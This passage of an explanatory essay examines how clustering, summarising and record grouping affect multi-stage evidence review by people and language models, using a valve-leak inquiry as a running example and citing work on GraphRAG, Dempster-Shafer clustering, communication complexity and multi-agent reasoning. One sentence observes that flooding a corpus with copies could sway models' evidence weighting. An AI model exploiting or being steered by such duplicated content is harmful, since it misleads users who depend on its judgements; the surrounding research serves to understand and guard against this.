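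Zhang, Choubey and colleagues (2024), in *SiReRAG*, measured more directly whether clustering by similarity brings together the items that a question needs. They took 1,000 questions from the multi-hop dataset MuSiQue, along with the passages supplied for them, and clustered all the passages as RAPTOR would. Of the pairs of passages needed for the same question, 19.14% landed in the same cluster. When they had GPT-4o name each passage's topic and clustered by topic instead, the share fell to 13.94%. About half of the pairs grouped by similarity were also grouped by topic, so the two methods combined would cover only about 23% of the pairs.

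Random clusters of 50 would keep far fewer pairs together, about 0.4% in a collection of 11,656 passages, the number that Zhang and colleagues indexed for MuSiQue. Similarity is therefore informative about which items belong together, but clustering by similarity still separated four out of five needed pairs in this test. A set of three items stays together only if all of its pairs do.

### Shared names and GraphRAG

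Two records on different subjects may mention the same person, place or component. Zhang and colleagues use these *entities* as a second way to group evidence. A language model breaks each passage into short factual statements and lists the named entities in each. All statements that mention the same entity form a group, so a statement with three entities belongs to three groups. The method leaves out statements with no named entity and tries to exclude common nouns such as "drug", which would join unrelated statements. In the MuSiQue dataset, the groups averaged 2.74 statements, and the largest had 168. Using these groups alongside similarity clusters improved answers by an average of at least 1.9% over the strongest competing method on three datasets.

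In the leak inquiry, the group for batch B contains the seal record and the supplier's notice, and the group for line 4 contains the seal record and the sensor reading. No group contains all three, because the notice and the sensor reading have no name in common. Someone has to link the notice to the sensor reading through the seal record.

GraphRAG follows such links automatically. Edge, Trinh and colleagues (2024), in *From Local to Global*, describe how it cuts the corpus into pieces of 600 tokens and has a language model extract the entities in each piece and the relationships between them. Each entity becomes a node in a graph, and each relationship becomes an edge, with more weight if the model found it more often. An algorithm called Leiden then looks for communities, which are groups of nodes with many edges among themselves. It tries to maximise a quantity called modularity:

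Q = (1/2*m*) Σ<sub>ij</sub> [A<sub>ij</sub> − k<sub>i</sub>k<sub>j</sub>/2*m*] δ<sub>ij</sub>

In an unweighted graph, *m* is the number of edges, A<sub>ij</sub> is 1 if nodes *i* and *j* share an edge and 0 if not, k<sub>i</sub> is the number of edges at node *i*, and δ<sub>ij</sub> is 1 if the two nodes are in the same community and 0 if not. Q is high if the communities contain more edges than they would if the edges were placed at random but every node kept its number of edges. The algorithm repeats the search inside each community to find smaller ones. It partitions the entities but produces an overlapping cover of the records, because a record that mentions several entities can contribute to several communities.

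A language model summarises each community. When someone asks a question, the model writes partial answers from batches of these summaries and scores each answer's usefulness from 0 to 100. The program discards answers that score 0 and combines the rest, starting with the highest-scoring.

This can explain the leak only if the model first extracts the batch number. By default GraphRAG looks for people, places and organisations. Edge and colleagues recommend giving it examples from the field when the domain is specialised, but an organiser who hadn't thought of seal batches would probably not include a batch number among them. The program also merges entities only if their names are identical, so if the supplier writes "lot B" instead of "batch B", the graph has two separate nodes. Edge and colleagues say that such duplicates rarely matter because they usually end up in the same community.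 This is plausible for a company with many of the same links under both names. But "batch B" is linked to valve V12 and "lot B" to the supplier, so they have no shared link to put them in the same community.

Even if batch B has only one node, the random seed could determine whether it is grouped with the valve, the supplier or neither. Hossain and Sarıyüce (2026), in *Core-based Hierarchies for Efficient GraphRAG*, prove that in a sparse graph, where most nodes have few edges, the number of partitions with almost the highest possible modularity grows exponentially with the size of the graph. The graph that Edge and colleagues built from news articles had 15,754 nodes and 19,520 edges, so moving a node with two edges to another community changes the proportion of edges inside communities by at most about 0.01 percentage points.

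Hossain and Sarıyüce propose building the clusters from *k-cores* instead. A k-core is what remains after repeatedly removing every node with fewer than *k* neighbours, and it is the same on every run. In their tests, with five language models as judges, this produced more comprehensive and varied answers at lower cost. It helps less with a rarely mentioned batch number, which has few neighbours and so falls into the outer layers of the graph, where the method handles leftover nodes separately. If the method separates the valve records, running it again won't reunite them.

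The quality of GraphRAG's answers depends less on the grouping than its design suggests. Edge and colleagues asked 125 questions about each of two corpora, one of podcast transcripts and one of news articles, with 1 to 1.7 million tokens each. A language model acting as judge found GraphRAG's answers more comprehensive than those from ordinary retrieval in 72% to 83% of comparisons. But they also ran the same question-answering procedure on shuffled pieces of the original text, without a graph, which amounts to using random clusters. The judge still preferred GraphRAG at its better settings, in 57% of comparisons on the podcasts and 64% on the news. The two methods did not differ significantly in the number of distinct factual claims per answer, averaging 31 to 34, compared with 25 to 27 for ordinary retrieval.

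Answering from the graph's most detailed summaries took 26% to 33% fewer tokens than answering from the full text, and its most general summaries took over 97% fewer. However, Edge and colleagues chose questions about broad themes rather than specific facts, so the experiment can't show which method would do better on the leak.

For more specific questions, the evidence is mixed. *When to use Graphs in RAG* (2025) cites recent studies in which graph-based systems frequently did worse than ordinary retrieval on real-world tasks. A graph's usefulness also depends heavily on what its edges represent. *Storyline Trees* (2026) includes a version of RAPTOR that uses the Leiden algorithm on a graph whose edges connect texts with similar embeddings. This graph has the same difficulty with unlike items as other similarity clustering, because it connects the supplier's notice to the valve only if their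 texts are alike.

### Grouping by conflict

Johan Schubert, a Swedish defence researcher, developed a rule that clusters items by how much they contradict each other, regardless of how similar they are. It came out of an intelligence system for tracking submarines, where sightings of several vessels arrive mixed together and an analyst has to work out which ones concern the same vessel. In *Fast Dempster-Shafer Clustering Using a Neural Network Structure*, Schubert reasons that two sightings that contradict each other are probably about different vessels, so he looks for the partition with the least contradiction inside its clusters.

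He measures contradiction with Dempster-Shafer theory, a way of combining uncertain evidence in which an item can support a claim to some degree and leave the rest of its weight uncommitted. Suppose one sighting gives 0.8 support to a submarine heading north, and another from the same hour gives 0.7 to one heading south. Their conflict is 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. For a whole partition, Schubert combines the conflicts in the individual clusters into a *metaconflict*:

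Mcf = 1 − (1 − c<sub>0</sub>)(1 − c<sub>1</sub>)(1 − c<sub>2</sub>) … (1 − c<sub>r</sub>)

Here c<sub>1</sub> to c<sub>r</sub> are the conflicts within the *r* clusters. Putting each sighting in its own cluster would remove all these conflicts, so c<sub>0</sub> adds a penalty if the number of clusters does not fit prior beliefs about the number of vessels. With conflicts of 0.1, 0.2 and 0 in three clusters and no penalty, the metaconflict is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 1 = 0.28.

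The program starts with a partition and calculates how moving each item to each of the other clusters would change the metaconflict. It makes the move that lowers the metaconflict most, and repeats until no single move helps. The result may not be the best partition, because sometimes only moving two items at once would improve it. The computing time also grows exponentially with the number of items, so Schubert devised a faster version based on a neural network. On artificial problems that had a conflict-free solution, both methods found one in the best of ten runs for up to 63 items in six clusters. The faster version was less reliable, with an average metaconflict of 0.398 on the largest of these problems, compared with 0.097 for the original. With 127 items in seven clusters, the faster version's best run left some conflict in four clusters.

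Grouping items by conflict can give the opposite result from grouping them by likeness. An embedding model would put "submarine heading north at ten knots" and "submarine heading south at ten knots" together because their wording is nearly the same, but Schubert's rule would separate them. When items don't contradict each other, his rule gives no basis for either grouping or separating them. He writes in *Clustering belief functions based on attracting and conflicting metalevel evidence* that a conflict of zero "is no indication at all" that two items belong together.

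This is true of the valve records. They are perfectly consistent, so moving one of them doesn't change the conflict among the three, and where they end up depends on what else is in each cluster. To address this, Schubert adds outside evidence of attraction. In his example, a conflict between two sightings suggests that the objects belong to different military units, but intercepted communications show that the objects are in contact, so they probably belong to the same unit. His extended method balances attraction against conflict according to how much information each provides. For the leak, a shared batch number could serve as the attraction if someone had extracted it.

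Schubert's rule can do harm when all the evidence concerns one event. If two sensors on line 4 read 70°C and 50°C at the same moment, a reviewer needs to see both readings to realise that one sensor is faulty, but the rule would assign them to different events. It would also tend to separate the testimony of the factory worker who said he saw Sacco fire from that of his colleague Constantino, which implies that the worker couldn't have seen it. The rule should be used earlier, when the organiser has records of several leaks and doesn't know which leak each record describes.

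### Random assignment

An organiser can also shuffle the records and deal them into 20 piles, without reading them or knowing anything about them. The chance that the three valve records land in the same pile is only about 1 in 400, but it is the same for every set of three, however different their subjects or vocabulary. A fair shuffle also prevents anyone with a stake in the outcome from controlling which records end up together.

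The drawback is that each reviewer receives 50 records with little in common. Reviewers have to learn the background of each record separately, and similar records that would have made a pattern obvious are spread over 20 reviewers. The shuffled texts in the GraphRAG experiment suggest that language models can cope with this when the question is about broad themes, but finding a connection between three minor details in a mixed set of records is harder.

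### How much of the evidence is local

Grouping by topic or similarity often works better than it does in the valve example. The 20 hospitals' reports of a rare side effect would use much the same words, so a similarity rule would probably send all 40 reports to one reviewer. Two trials that compare different drugs with a placebo would also be close together, as would two copies of one laboratory result. Coherent clusters therefore preserve aggregate patterns, comparisons and repetition well, but they are weakest where each item supplies a different step in a chain of reasoning.

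A coherent cluster is also easier to judge. Its reviewer can be a specialist, compare each item with similar ones, and write a report that makes sense as a whole. The direct evidence for this comes mostly from studies of how to divide individual documents. In *M3DocDep*, Shin, Park and colleagues (2026) reconstructed the hierarchy of sections in long industrial documents and cut the documents at section boundaries, keeping figures with their captions. With the same search methods and the same limit on the length of each piece, this improved a standard measure of retrieval by 1.1% to 15.3% and the accuracy of answers by 4.5% to 15.3%. *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (2026) compared cuts based on meaning with random cuts that produced pieces of similar sizes. The cuts based on meaning were better at keeping coherent units of language intact. Neither experiment tested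 whether a reviewer makes better judgements about a coherent group of separate documents.

The disagreement is about how many decisive inferences depend only on items from a single subject, which nobody seems to have measured in a real inquiry. The 19% from MuSiQue is probably too pessimistic, because its questions were written to require facts from separate passages. But by the time an investigation is dividing 1,000 records, it has often already ruled out whatever a specialist could find in one department's files. An organiser who suspects a local cause has good reason to cluster by similarity or topic, while one who has already looked for local causes has more reason to use shared entities or random assignment.

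| Rule | Cost | Sets it tends to preserve | Characteristic failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Almost none | Items from one source that check each other | Separates a claim from independent evidence for or against it |
| Time | Almost none, if records have dates | Causes and effects close together in time | Separates a slow cause from its effect |
| Case | Low, if records name the case | Facts about one event or machine, including two of the three valve records | Leaves out general knowledge, such as the supplier's notice |
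| Topic labels | One short reading per item | Items with the same main subject | Ignores minor details, and depends on the list of subjects |
| Embedding similarity | One embedding per item, plus clustering | Repetition, aggregate patterns, comparisons of like with like | Separates steps of an argument that use different vocabulary |
| Entity links | A language model has to read every item | Chains of items with names in common, possibly all three valve records | Misses names that nobody extracted or that appear in different forms, and places rare ones almost arbitrarily |
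| Conflict | A formal statement of each item and a comparison of every pair | Consistent items about one event | Separates contradictory evidence about the same event, and has no preference among consistent items |
| Random | Almost none | No kind in particular, with an equal chance for every set of the same size | Separates most sets, and gives reviewers unrelated items |

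## What is lost when each cluster is summarised separately

Suppose the three valve records are in different clusters and each one-page report has room for five of the 50 records. The reviewer of the maintenance logs would be right, given what they can see, to rank a pump that tripped the week before the leak, a missed inspection and a complaint about a worn gasket above a seal change five months earlier.

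### The chance that every piece gets through

A report that includes five of 50 records keeps an average record with probability 0.1. If each of the three valve records has this chance and the reviewers choose independently, all three are kept with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001. A pair would be kept with probability 0.01. For an even chance of keeping all three, the probability for each record would have to be 0.79. Each report would then include about 40 of its 50 records, and the upper-level judge would read most of the corpus.

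Even 0.001 is an overestimate, because it assumes that reviewers pick five records at random. A reviewer who picks the five most striking records is less likely to include a routine seal change. If each of the three records has a 0.02 chance of being picked, all three survive about eight times in a million. For this leak, careful selection therefore does worse than random selection, although it does far better when a single record settles the matter.

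Each extra layer of summarising increases the loss. If the corpus were so large that the first reports also had to be summarised, and this second layer also kept a tenth of the records it received, each record would reach the judge with probability 0.01, and the probability that all three reach the judge would be one in a million.

The calculation assumes that the reviewers choose independently. Suppose instead that there is a one in ten chance that the organiser tells every reviewer to report anything about seals and temperatures, and that otherwise none of the three records is reported. Each record still has a one in ten chance of being reported, but all three are now reported together or not at all, so the chance of keeping all three is 0.1 instead of 0.001. A shared instruction can therefore help more than longer reports, if someone can guess what to put in it.

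Experiments with language models show a similar loss. In a "hidden profile" task, borrowed from social psychology, each group member has some facts that the others lack, and the facts they all share point to the wrong answer. Li, Naito and Shirado (2025) assembled 65 such tasks in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*. In one, four agents choose where to evacuate people. One agent is told that a river is just below the level of a bridge, and another that a dam upstream is about to release water. Together these facts rule out the town across the bridge, but the first doesn't do so alone, and the second means little without the height of the river.

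Li and colleagues tested 15 models, including versions of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5. Agents that each had part of the evidence and could discuss it chose correctly 30.1% of the time on average, while a single agent with all the facts did so 80.7% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best in the group setting, scoring 67.1%, compared with 98.1% when it had full information.

On 18 of the tasks, they then made every agent disclose all its facts in the first round, to find the stage at which the evidence was lost. GPT-4.1's score rose from 3.7% to 92.6%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 17.3% to 98.2%, so the agents could combine the facts once they had them. Adding an agent that summarised what the others had already disclosed helped less, with scores of 24.1% and 71.3% respectively. Most of the loss therefore came from facts that nobody mentioned. Human groups had a milder version of the problem. On three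 of the tasks, 38.5% of their members chose correctly after a discussion, compared with 60.4% of people who had all the facts.

These tasks are harder than a partitioned inquiry in one respect, because the facts that every agent has are misleading. But the agents can also talk for several rounds, and each has only a few facts that the others lack, so disclosing them all takes very little communication. Disclosing everything in a cluster of 50 records would mean passing on all 50.

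### Three kinds of loss

Reports can lose information, but the reviewers can also make mistakes, and so can the judge who combines their work. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?*, separate these losses for a system that cuts a long text into chunks. A worker model reads each chunk, and a manager model combines the workers' outputs. The chunks correspond to clusters and the outputs to reports. The system's fidelity, meaning its score as a fraction of the ideal score, is a product of three ratios:

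ρ<sub>system</sub> = ρ<sub>task</sub> × ρ<sub>aggregator</sub> × ρ<sub>model</sub>

The task ratio is the score that the best available manager would get from perfect reports in the prescribed format, divided by the ideal score. The aggregator ratio is the actual manager's score divided by the best manager's score when both have perfect reports. The model ratio is the actual manager's score on the workers' real, flawed reports divided by its score on perfect ones. If the ratios are 0.5, 0.9 and 0.8, they multiply to 0.36, so the system retains 36% of the ideal score. Perfect reports and the best available manager would raise this only to 50%.

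Xu and colleagues define each loss as L = −log ρ, which turns the product into a sum:

L<sub>system</sub> = L<sub>task</sub> + L<sub>aggregator</sub> + L<sub>model</sub>

They describe three regimes. In the first, all the losses are negligible, as when someone looks up one fact that lies inside one chunk. In the second, which they call the "silo effect", the task loss dominates because the answer depends on connections between chunks, and better models don't help. In the third, "brain fog", the model loss dominates because the text is so long that a single reader becomes confused. They expect splitting to help most in this third regime.

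The formula is exact, but its terms depend on what counts as a perfect report. If it means the report of a reviewer who knew about the supplier's notice, it would include the seal change among the five records. By that standard, the format loses nothing and the omission is the reviewer's mistake. The task term captures the loss from separation only if a perfect report means the best one somebody could write from the cluster alone. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the terms cannot be observed directly from test scores, so they estimate them indirectly.

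An example from Xu and colleagues shows how much the format of the workers' answers matters. The task is to find the second-smallest number in a long list split into chunks. Suppose one chunk has 3, 8 and 90, and another has 5, 40 and 60, so the answer is 5. If each worker follows the original instruction, they return 8 and 40, and the manager can't recover the 5. If each returns its two smallest numbers, the manager receives 3, 8, 5 and 40 and can find the answer. This always works, because any number outside the two smallest in its chunk has at least two smaller numbers there, so it can't be second-smallest overall. A planner model in their system rewrote the workers' instructions in this way.

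The same repair works less well when rankings depend on totals across chunks. *Semantic Atoms for Scalable Text Analysis in Data Analytics* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for finding the *k* most common themes in thousands of complaints. The system splits the complaints into random chunks and keeps up to *r* candidate themes from each, where *r* is at least *k*. In a controlled test, setting *r* equal to *k* was enough when the *k*th theme was clearly more common than the next one. When the two were nearly tied, *r* had to be larger, because a theme could be among the most common overall without ranking near the top in every chunk.

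Both repairs rely on a known connection between an item's rank in its cluster and its importance overall. When workers are looking for the smallest numbers in a list, they can safely drop a number that is large within its chunk, because it can't be one of the smallest overall. Maintenance records lack this connection, since a seal change that looks trivial among them may still explain the leak. Asking each reviewer for the ten most suspicious records instead of five would help only if the seal change ranked sixth to tenth.

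### How long a report has to be

Better reviewers can't remove all of this loss. Communication complexity, a branch of computer science, studies how much information people must exchange to answer a question when each has part of the input. *Communication Complexity (for Algorithm Designers)* (Roughgarden, 2015) starts with a simple model in which Alice and Bob have separate inputs. Alice sends Bob one message, based only on her own input, and Bob must then answer a question about both inputs.

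Suppose there are *n* seal batches. Alice knows from the maintenance logs which batches the plant fitted, and Bob knows from the supplier which ones are faulty. Bob must use a message from Alice to decide whether the plant fitted any faulty batch. Alice could have any of 2<sup>*n*</sup> sets. If her message is always shorter than *n* bits, there are fewer than 2<sup>*n*</sup> possible messages, so at least two sets must produce the same one. Some batch belongs to one of these sets and not the other. If that is the only faulty batch, the right answer differs between the two cases. But Bob receives the same message in both, so he gets one of them wrong.

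Each report still needs on the order of *n* bits if Alice and Bob both send reports to a judge. If a short report from Alice were enough for the judge, it would also be enough for Bob, since he could write his own report and then do the judge's job himself. The same argument applies with the roles reversed.

The limit is nearly as strict if the judge may sometimes be wrong. Roughgarden explains that a single message still needs on the order of *n* bits when Bob has to be right only two-thirds of the time. *Gap-Majority Lemmas in Communication Complexity* (2026) states a version in which the sets share at most one element and the answer has to be right only 50.1% of the time, on inputs from a suitably difficult distribution. Exchanging several messages doesn't help in the worst case, because the linear limit holds for any number of rounds (*The Round Complexity of Small Set Intersection*,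 2013). It helps a great deal, however, if Bob has only one faulty batch in mind. With 1,000 possible batches, he can name it to Alice in ten bits and she can reply in one.

The limit isn't very restrictive for a single known question. With 1,000 batches, a reviewer can mark each one as fitted or not in 1,000 bits, which fit on a page. *The non-adaptive query complexity of testing k-parities* (2012) proves that one message needs on the order of *k* log *k* bits if the range of possible batch numbers is much larger but each reviewer has at most *k* of them. A reviewer who knows that batch numbers matter can therefore list every batch in 50 records.

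In the leak inquiry, nobody knows which details matter. A record might connect with another cluster through a batch, a person, a date, a pressure or a temperature. If each of the 50 records has 20 such details, a report that preserved every possible link would have 1,000 entries. At five words each, they would fill about ten pages, so a one-page report could keep about a tenth of them. This estimate is pessimistic, because an experienced reviewer could safely ignore some details. A machine-readable index attached to each report could be much more compact than prose, but it would match only identical details, such as a batch number, and wouldn't connect a limit of 60°C with a line at 70°C.

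Other questions need almost no communication. If the inquiry wants to know whether the plant replaced an odd number of valves during the year, each reviewer can count the replacements in their own cluster and report one bit, for odd or even. Roughgarden gives this parity problem as an example in which one bit from Alice is enough. It has the same structure as the two coins, so even strong synergy doesn't require long reports. But the reviewers need instructions to report that bit, because a reviewer who has to decide whether a coin toss is relevant will probably leave it out.

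Rizvi-Martel, Bhattamishra and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits and Limitations of Communication in Multi-Agent Reasoning*, extend this kind of analysis to groups of language models that each read a different part of the input. They model the readers as simplified transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, and compare three tasks:

| Task | Example from the plant | Messages needed |
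|---|---|---|
| Looking up one fact | Which seals does valve V12 have? | A constant number, because only the reader with the answer has to reply |
| Tracking a running state, such as parity | Did the plant replace an odd number of valves? | About one per reader |
| Following a chain of *k* facts | Who supplied the seals on the valve that leaked? | About *k*, one after another |

The third task is a form of recursive questioning, which isn't possible when all the readers report once, at the same time. Adding readers allows more text to be handled, but in the worst case it doesn't shorten the chain. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues also give every reader the full question at the start, whereas the reviewers in the leak inquiry know that line 4 leaked, but not that they should follow a chain from a valve to its seals and then to a supplier's notice.

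### Judges who see one step of an argument

Reading only selected evidence can cause errors even when the person who selected it has read everything. Ought (2020), a research organisation that studied how to break reasoning into small pieces, tested this in *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it, which the expert had to be at least 90% sure was true or at least 90% sure was false. The expert built a case for the claim from sub-claims and supporting quotations. A second expert added quotations meant to undermine each step.

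Each judge saw only one step of the case and estimated how likely that step was to be valid. For example, one judge might decide whether two quotations supported a sub-claim, while another decided whether the sub-claims, if true, supported the main claim. At least four judges assessed each step. The procedure accepted a claim only if every step passed.

Ought collected 2,722 judgements on 49 claims, 24 true and 25 false. Judges who saw only the claim did no better than chance. The procedure with sub-claims and quotations classified 69% of the claims correctly. It accepted 11 claims, 10 of which were true, but rejected the other 14 true ones. A version with quotations but no sub-claims classified 65% correctly, and the experiment was too small to show a difference between the two.

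The 69% accuracy is probably too high, because the researchers chose the cut-offs for accepting a step after seeing the data. At two other settings, the accuracy was 59% and 55%, and rejecting every claim would have scored 51%. The judges disagreed widely about the same steps and tended to believe what they read. The judges' average estimate was usually above 50% even for sub-claims and claims that the experts considered false.

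At one of these settings, nine false claims got through. In eight of them, the judges hadn't noticed that evidence for part of the claim was missing. One was that Ebert was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world although China had banned the film. The sub-claims established that the film made political statements and that Ebert was excited to see the film spreading. But he was excited about its artistic treatment of history, not its politics. The second expert couldn't point this out, because the rules allowed only quotations as rebuttals and no quotation can show that something is absent.

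In other cases, a quotation was convincing alone but the rest of the review cancelled it. Ought describes this with conditional probabilities, where S is the claim, q is the quotation and t is the whole text:

P(S | q) > 0.6, but P(S | q, t) < 0.1

One false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. The quotations referred to the characters as "kids" and "brats", but other remarks in the review implied that they were older, including one that a member of the group had graduated from college. A rebuttal could have only about 200 characters of text, while the relevant context might be spread over a 5,000-character review. A laboratory finding misleads in the same way when the calibration log that discredits it is in another cluster.

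Short quotations also failed to convey some true claims. One review praised a film indirectly, by describing a series of small humiliations its main character suffers. No single sentence revealed much about the film's quality, but the paragraph as a whole was favourable.

Ought expected that larger trees and rebuttals in the expert's own words would reduce these errors, but hadn't tested either. The experiment is weak evidence about judges in general, because Ought's own staff wrote the claims and knew what the study was for. It is also probably too optimistic as a model of partitioned reading, because the experts had read the whole review before they chose the quotations, while a reviewer in a lower-level round has read only one cluster.

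### When one long reading loses more

A single reader given the whole corpus can lose information too. Xu and colleagues tested several 2024 models on texts of increasing length. When asked to find the value paired with a given key in a long list, Llama 3.1 70B was always right at up to 32,000 tokens, but its accuracy fell to 91% at 64,000 tokens and 15% at 128,000, the longest text it accepts. GPT-4o made no mistakes on this task at any length. On the harder task of finding the *k*th largest or smallest number in a list, its accuracy fell from 67% at 1,000 tokens to 33% at 128,000.

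They then compared reading all 128,000 tokens at once with splitting them into chunks of 1,000 to 64,000 tokens. Scores run from 0 to 1 and measure overlap with the correct answer for open questions, overlap with a reference summary for summaries, and the proportion correct for the other tasks. The "split" columns give the best result across all chunk sizes.

| Task | GPT-4o mini, whole | GPT-4o mini, split | Llama 70B, whole | Llama 70B, split |
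|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the value for a key | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.15 | 1.00 |
| Finding the *k*th largest or smallest number | 0.11 | 0.55 | 0.09 | 0.57 |
| Open questions about a text | 0.23 | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| Multiple-choice questions | 0.31 | 0.48 | 0.23 | 0.46 |
| Summarising a book | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| Naming a masked character in a script | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.17 |

Splitting helped on five of the six tasks. On the number task, both of these models did better with chunks than the stronger GPT-4o did with the whole list. The gains are largest where each chunk is useful on its own. They are also somewhat inflated, because the table reports the best result from seven chunk sizes. With the smallest chunks, Llama scored 0.15 on the multiple-choice questions, worse than the 0.23 it got from the whole text. Each question has four options, so neither score is better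 than guessing.

The exception was the task of naming the masked character, where the clues lie in conversations throughout the script. Llama did better the less the text was divided, scoring 0.04 with chunks of 1,000 tokens and 0.17 with chunks of 64,000. Overlapping neighbouring chunks by 1,000 tokens made no difference at the two chunk sizes tested. Xu and colleagues take this task as their example of the silo effect. The pattern fits, but the task was so hard for these models that one given the whole script was right less than a fifth of the time. The result is therefore weak evidence of how much a good reader would lose.

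Xu and colleagues also tried giving the model only the passages that a search matched to the question. On the open questions, Llama's score fell from 0.56 to 0.14 with a keyword search and to 0.38 with embeddings. Evidently, selecting each passage by its own apparent relevance can hurt the model's answers more than having it read a long and confusing text.

They argue that splitting must eventually do better than a single reading as texts get longer. Their proof assumes that a single reader's loss grows faster than the length of the text, while each chunk adds at most a fixed loss. The first assumption is plausible for some models, given how suddenly Llama failed between 64,000 and 128,000 tokens. But the second leaves out cases like the leak, where separation can destroy the answer entirely. Splitting could also be better than a single reading and still be poor, because a fixed loss per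 chunk adds up. If every chunk retains 99% of the fidelity, 20 chunks retain 82% and 100 chunks retain 37%.

A later comparison by Rizvi-Martel and colleagues supports this for simple tasks. They tested Llama 3.3 70B on finding one fact in a long document. When several copies of the model each read the whole document and voted, accuracy fell as the document grew. When the copies read separate chunks and passed their findings to a manager, accuracy stayed constant. On chains of facts, splitting the text and asking for one link at a time generally beat voting, especially for long chains. Voting sometimes did better on chains of four, the shortest tested, probably because each extra exchange added a chance of error.

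The results of Li and colleagues, in which a single reader easily beat a group, don't contradict this. Their tasks had only about a dozen facts, so length barely affected the single reader and separation caused nearly all of the difference. Xu and colleagues tested long texts with mostly local questions. In an inquiry with 1,000 records and an unknown cause, length and separation are both problems, and neither experiment measures which does more harm in that case. Nobody seems to have repeated the comparison by Xu and colleagues with 2026 models. Newer models can probably read longer texts before they become unreliable, which would make a single reading, or at least larger clusters, the better choice for more inquiries.

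The best cluster size can be hard to predict. On the open questions, Llama scored 0.44 with chunks of 1,000 tokens, 0.63 with 16,000 and 0.41 with 64,000. Xu and colleagues suggest trying each size on a few documents. With five documents per size, this identified the best size in four of six combinations of model and task. But the method requires documents whose right answers are already known, so an organiser investigating a leak would have to test the sizes on old cases and hope that the new one is similar.

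## How the grouping changes the weight evidence receives

A detail included in the reports can still count for too much or too little, depending on how many reports mention it. Suppose a rival explanation of the leak is that a vibrating pump shook the valve loose. Four records mention the vibration: a technician's log entry, a shift report that repeats it, an email quoting the shift report, and the minutes of a meeting where someone read out the email. If these records are all in one cluster, the upper-level judge reads about the vibration once. If they are in four clusters, four reports may mention it, and the judge will probably see this as strong support.

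### False splits and false merges

All four records come from one technician's observation. An *evidence root* is the observation or source from which one or more items get their information about a claim. The root depends on the claim. Two news articles might take a price from the same press release but contain separate interviews, so they would share a root for the price but not for what the interviewees said.

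A *false split* counts one root as several, and a *false merge* counts several roots as one. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the pump caused the leak, and a technician is three times as likely to notice vibration if it did. One technician's observation raises the probability to 25%, and independent observations by four technicians raise it to 90%. A judge who mistakes four copies of one observation for four independent observations therefore arrives at 90% instead of 25%. Mistaking four independent observations for copies causes the reverse error.

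Dividing the records for reading does not have to cause either mistake. A cluster of 50 records normally contains many roots, and a careful report can state that four people noticed the vibration separately. The mistakes arise when the judge treats each report as one unit of evidence, either by tallying how many reports support each explanation or by giving a claim more weight because it appears in four of them.

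### How much the boundaries sway a language model

In *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and Wang measured the effect of both mistakes. They used 66 claims for which crowd workers had identified separate pieces of evidence, and 138 disputed questions with web pages. Each prompt contained evidence for both sides, and they recorded how the model divided its probability between two complete answers, one for each side.

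The false-split comparison used four 40-word passages from one document, presented either as one 160-word record or as four 40-word records. The false-merge comparison used four 40-word passages from four separate documents, presented in the same two ways. Within each comparison, both versions contained the same 160 words in the same order.

Splitting one document into four records raised the probability of the answer it supported by 10 to 33 percentage points, and merging four documents into one record lowered it by 9 to 32 points. The two effects are about the same size, so these models seem to have responded mainly to the number of records and much less to whether the records had a common source. In a related test, adding three copies of a passage moved the models' choices by 9 to 49 points, and replacing the copies with passages from three other sources added only another 0.4 to 16 points.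 Anyone able to flood a corpus with copies could exploit this.

The four-record version also had three more headings and 43 to 63 more tokens, and these could have caused some of the effect. Liu and colleagues therefore ran a matched control in which every prompt had six labelled slots and the same length. The 160 words either filled one slot, leaving three empty, or were spread over four. The effect had the expected direction in all 16 combinations of model, dataset and type of mistake, and was statistically distinguishable from zero in 12. But it shrank to between 0.6 and 13 points, so a large part of the original effect probably came from the extra headings and length.

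A later panel, which used 48 pairs of fictional products and the same six slots, gave more mixed results. In one version, four records restated a single marketing brief in different styles, and in the other they came from a laboratory, a user panel, an endurance test and service data. The table shows the results in percentage points. Where a cell has two figures, the first is for the crowd-sorted claims and the second for the web questions.

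| Model | Gain from splitting: first test | Matched control | Products | Loss from merging: first test | Matched control | Products |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 26.4, 25.2 | 5.9, 8.3 | 18.5 | 25.2, 24.7 | 11.3, 8.0 | −4.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 20.6, 24.4 | 1.2, 10.0 | 9.7 | 31.8, 31.6 | 7.5, 13.3 | 5.4 |
| Phi-4-mini | 14.5, 10.3 | 0.6, 1.2 | 27.4 | 9.1, 10.1 | 1.0, 1.3 | 15.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 32.7, 25.2 | 6.5, 3.2 | −4.4 | 31.2, 26.7 | 2.3, 1.5 | 3.0 |

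Two of the eight product results are in the opposite direction from what was expected. Some of the averages also hide very large effects of order. For Qwen3-8B, keeping the four independent records separate raised their influence by 41 points in one order and lowered it by 50 in the reverse order. The −4.3 in the table is the average of these two changes, so we can learn very little about grouping from it.

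The whole programme included 104,402 trials on six models, but the central test used only the four small open models in the table, the largest with about 8 billion parameters. That test also put all the evidence in one prompt, so it shows how an upper-level judge might react to the number of reports but does not test a full two-level procedure. In the web questions, pages on different sites count as separate roots, although some of them may have had a common origin.

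Other results suggest that models aren't always so easily swayed. When Liu and colleagues asked factual questions and repeated one wrong source up to eight times, accuracy fell by 27 points for Phi-4-mini but by 1.4 points for Qwen3-8B, a drop that could be chance. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that most models discount exact repetitions much more than one would predict from their response to a single message.

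Newer models can combine evidence very accurately if they are told how it is related. In *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) gave four current models sets of six short reports and told them exactly how the reports depended on each other. Grouping the reports under source headings instead of listing them in order of arrival barely changed average accuracy. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol were almost exactly right with either layout. This is reassuring about the models' arithmetic, but nobody running an inquiry could give them exact figures for how the reports depend on each other.

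### Equal numbers of groups, different evidence

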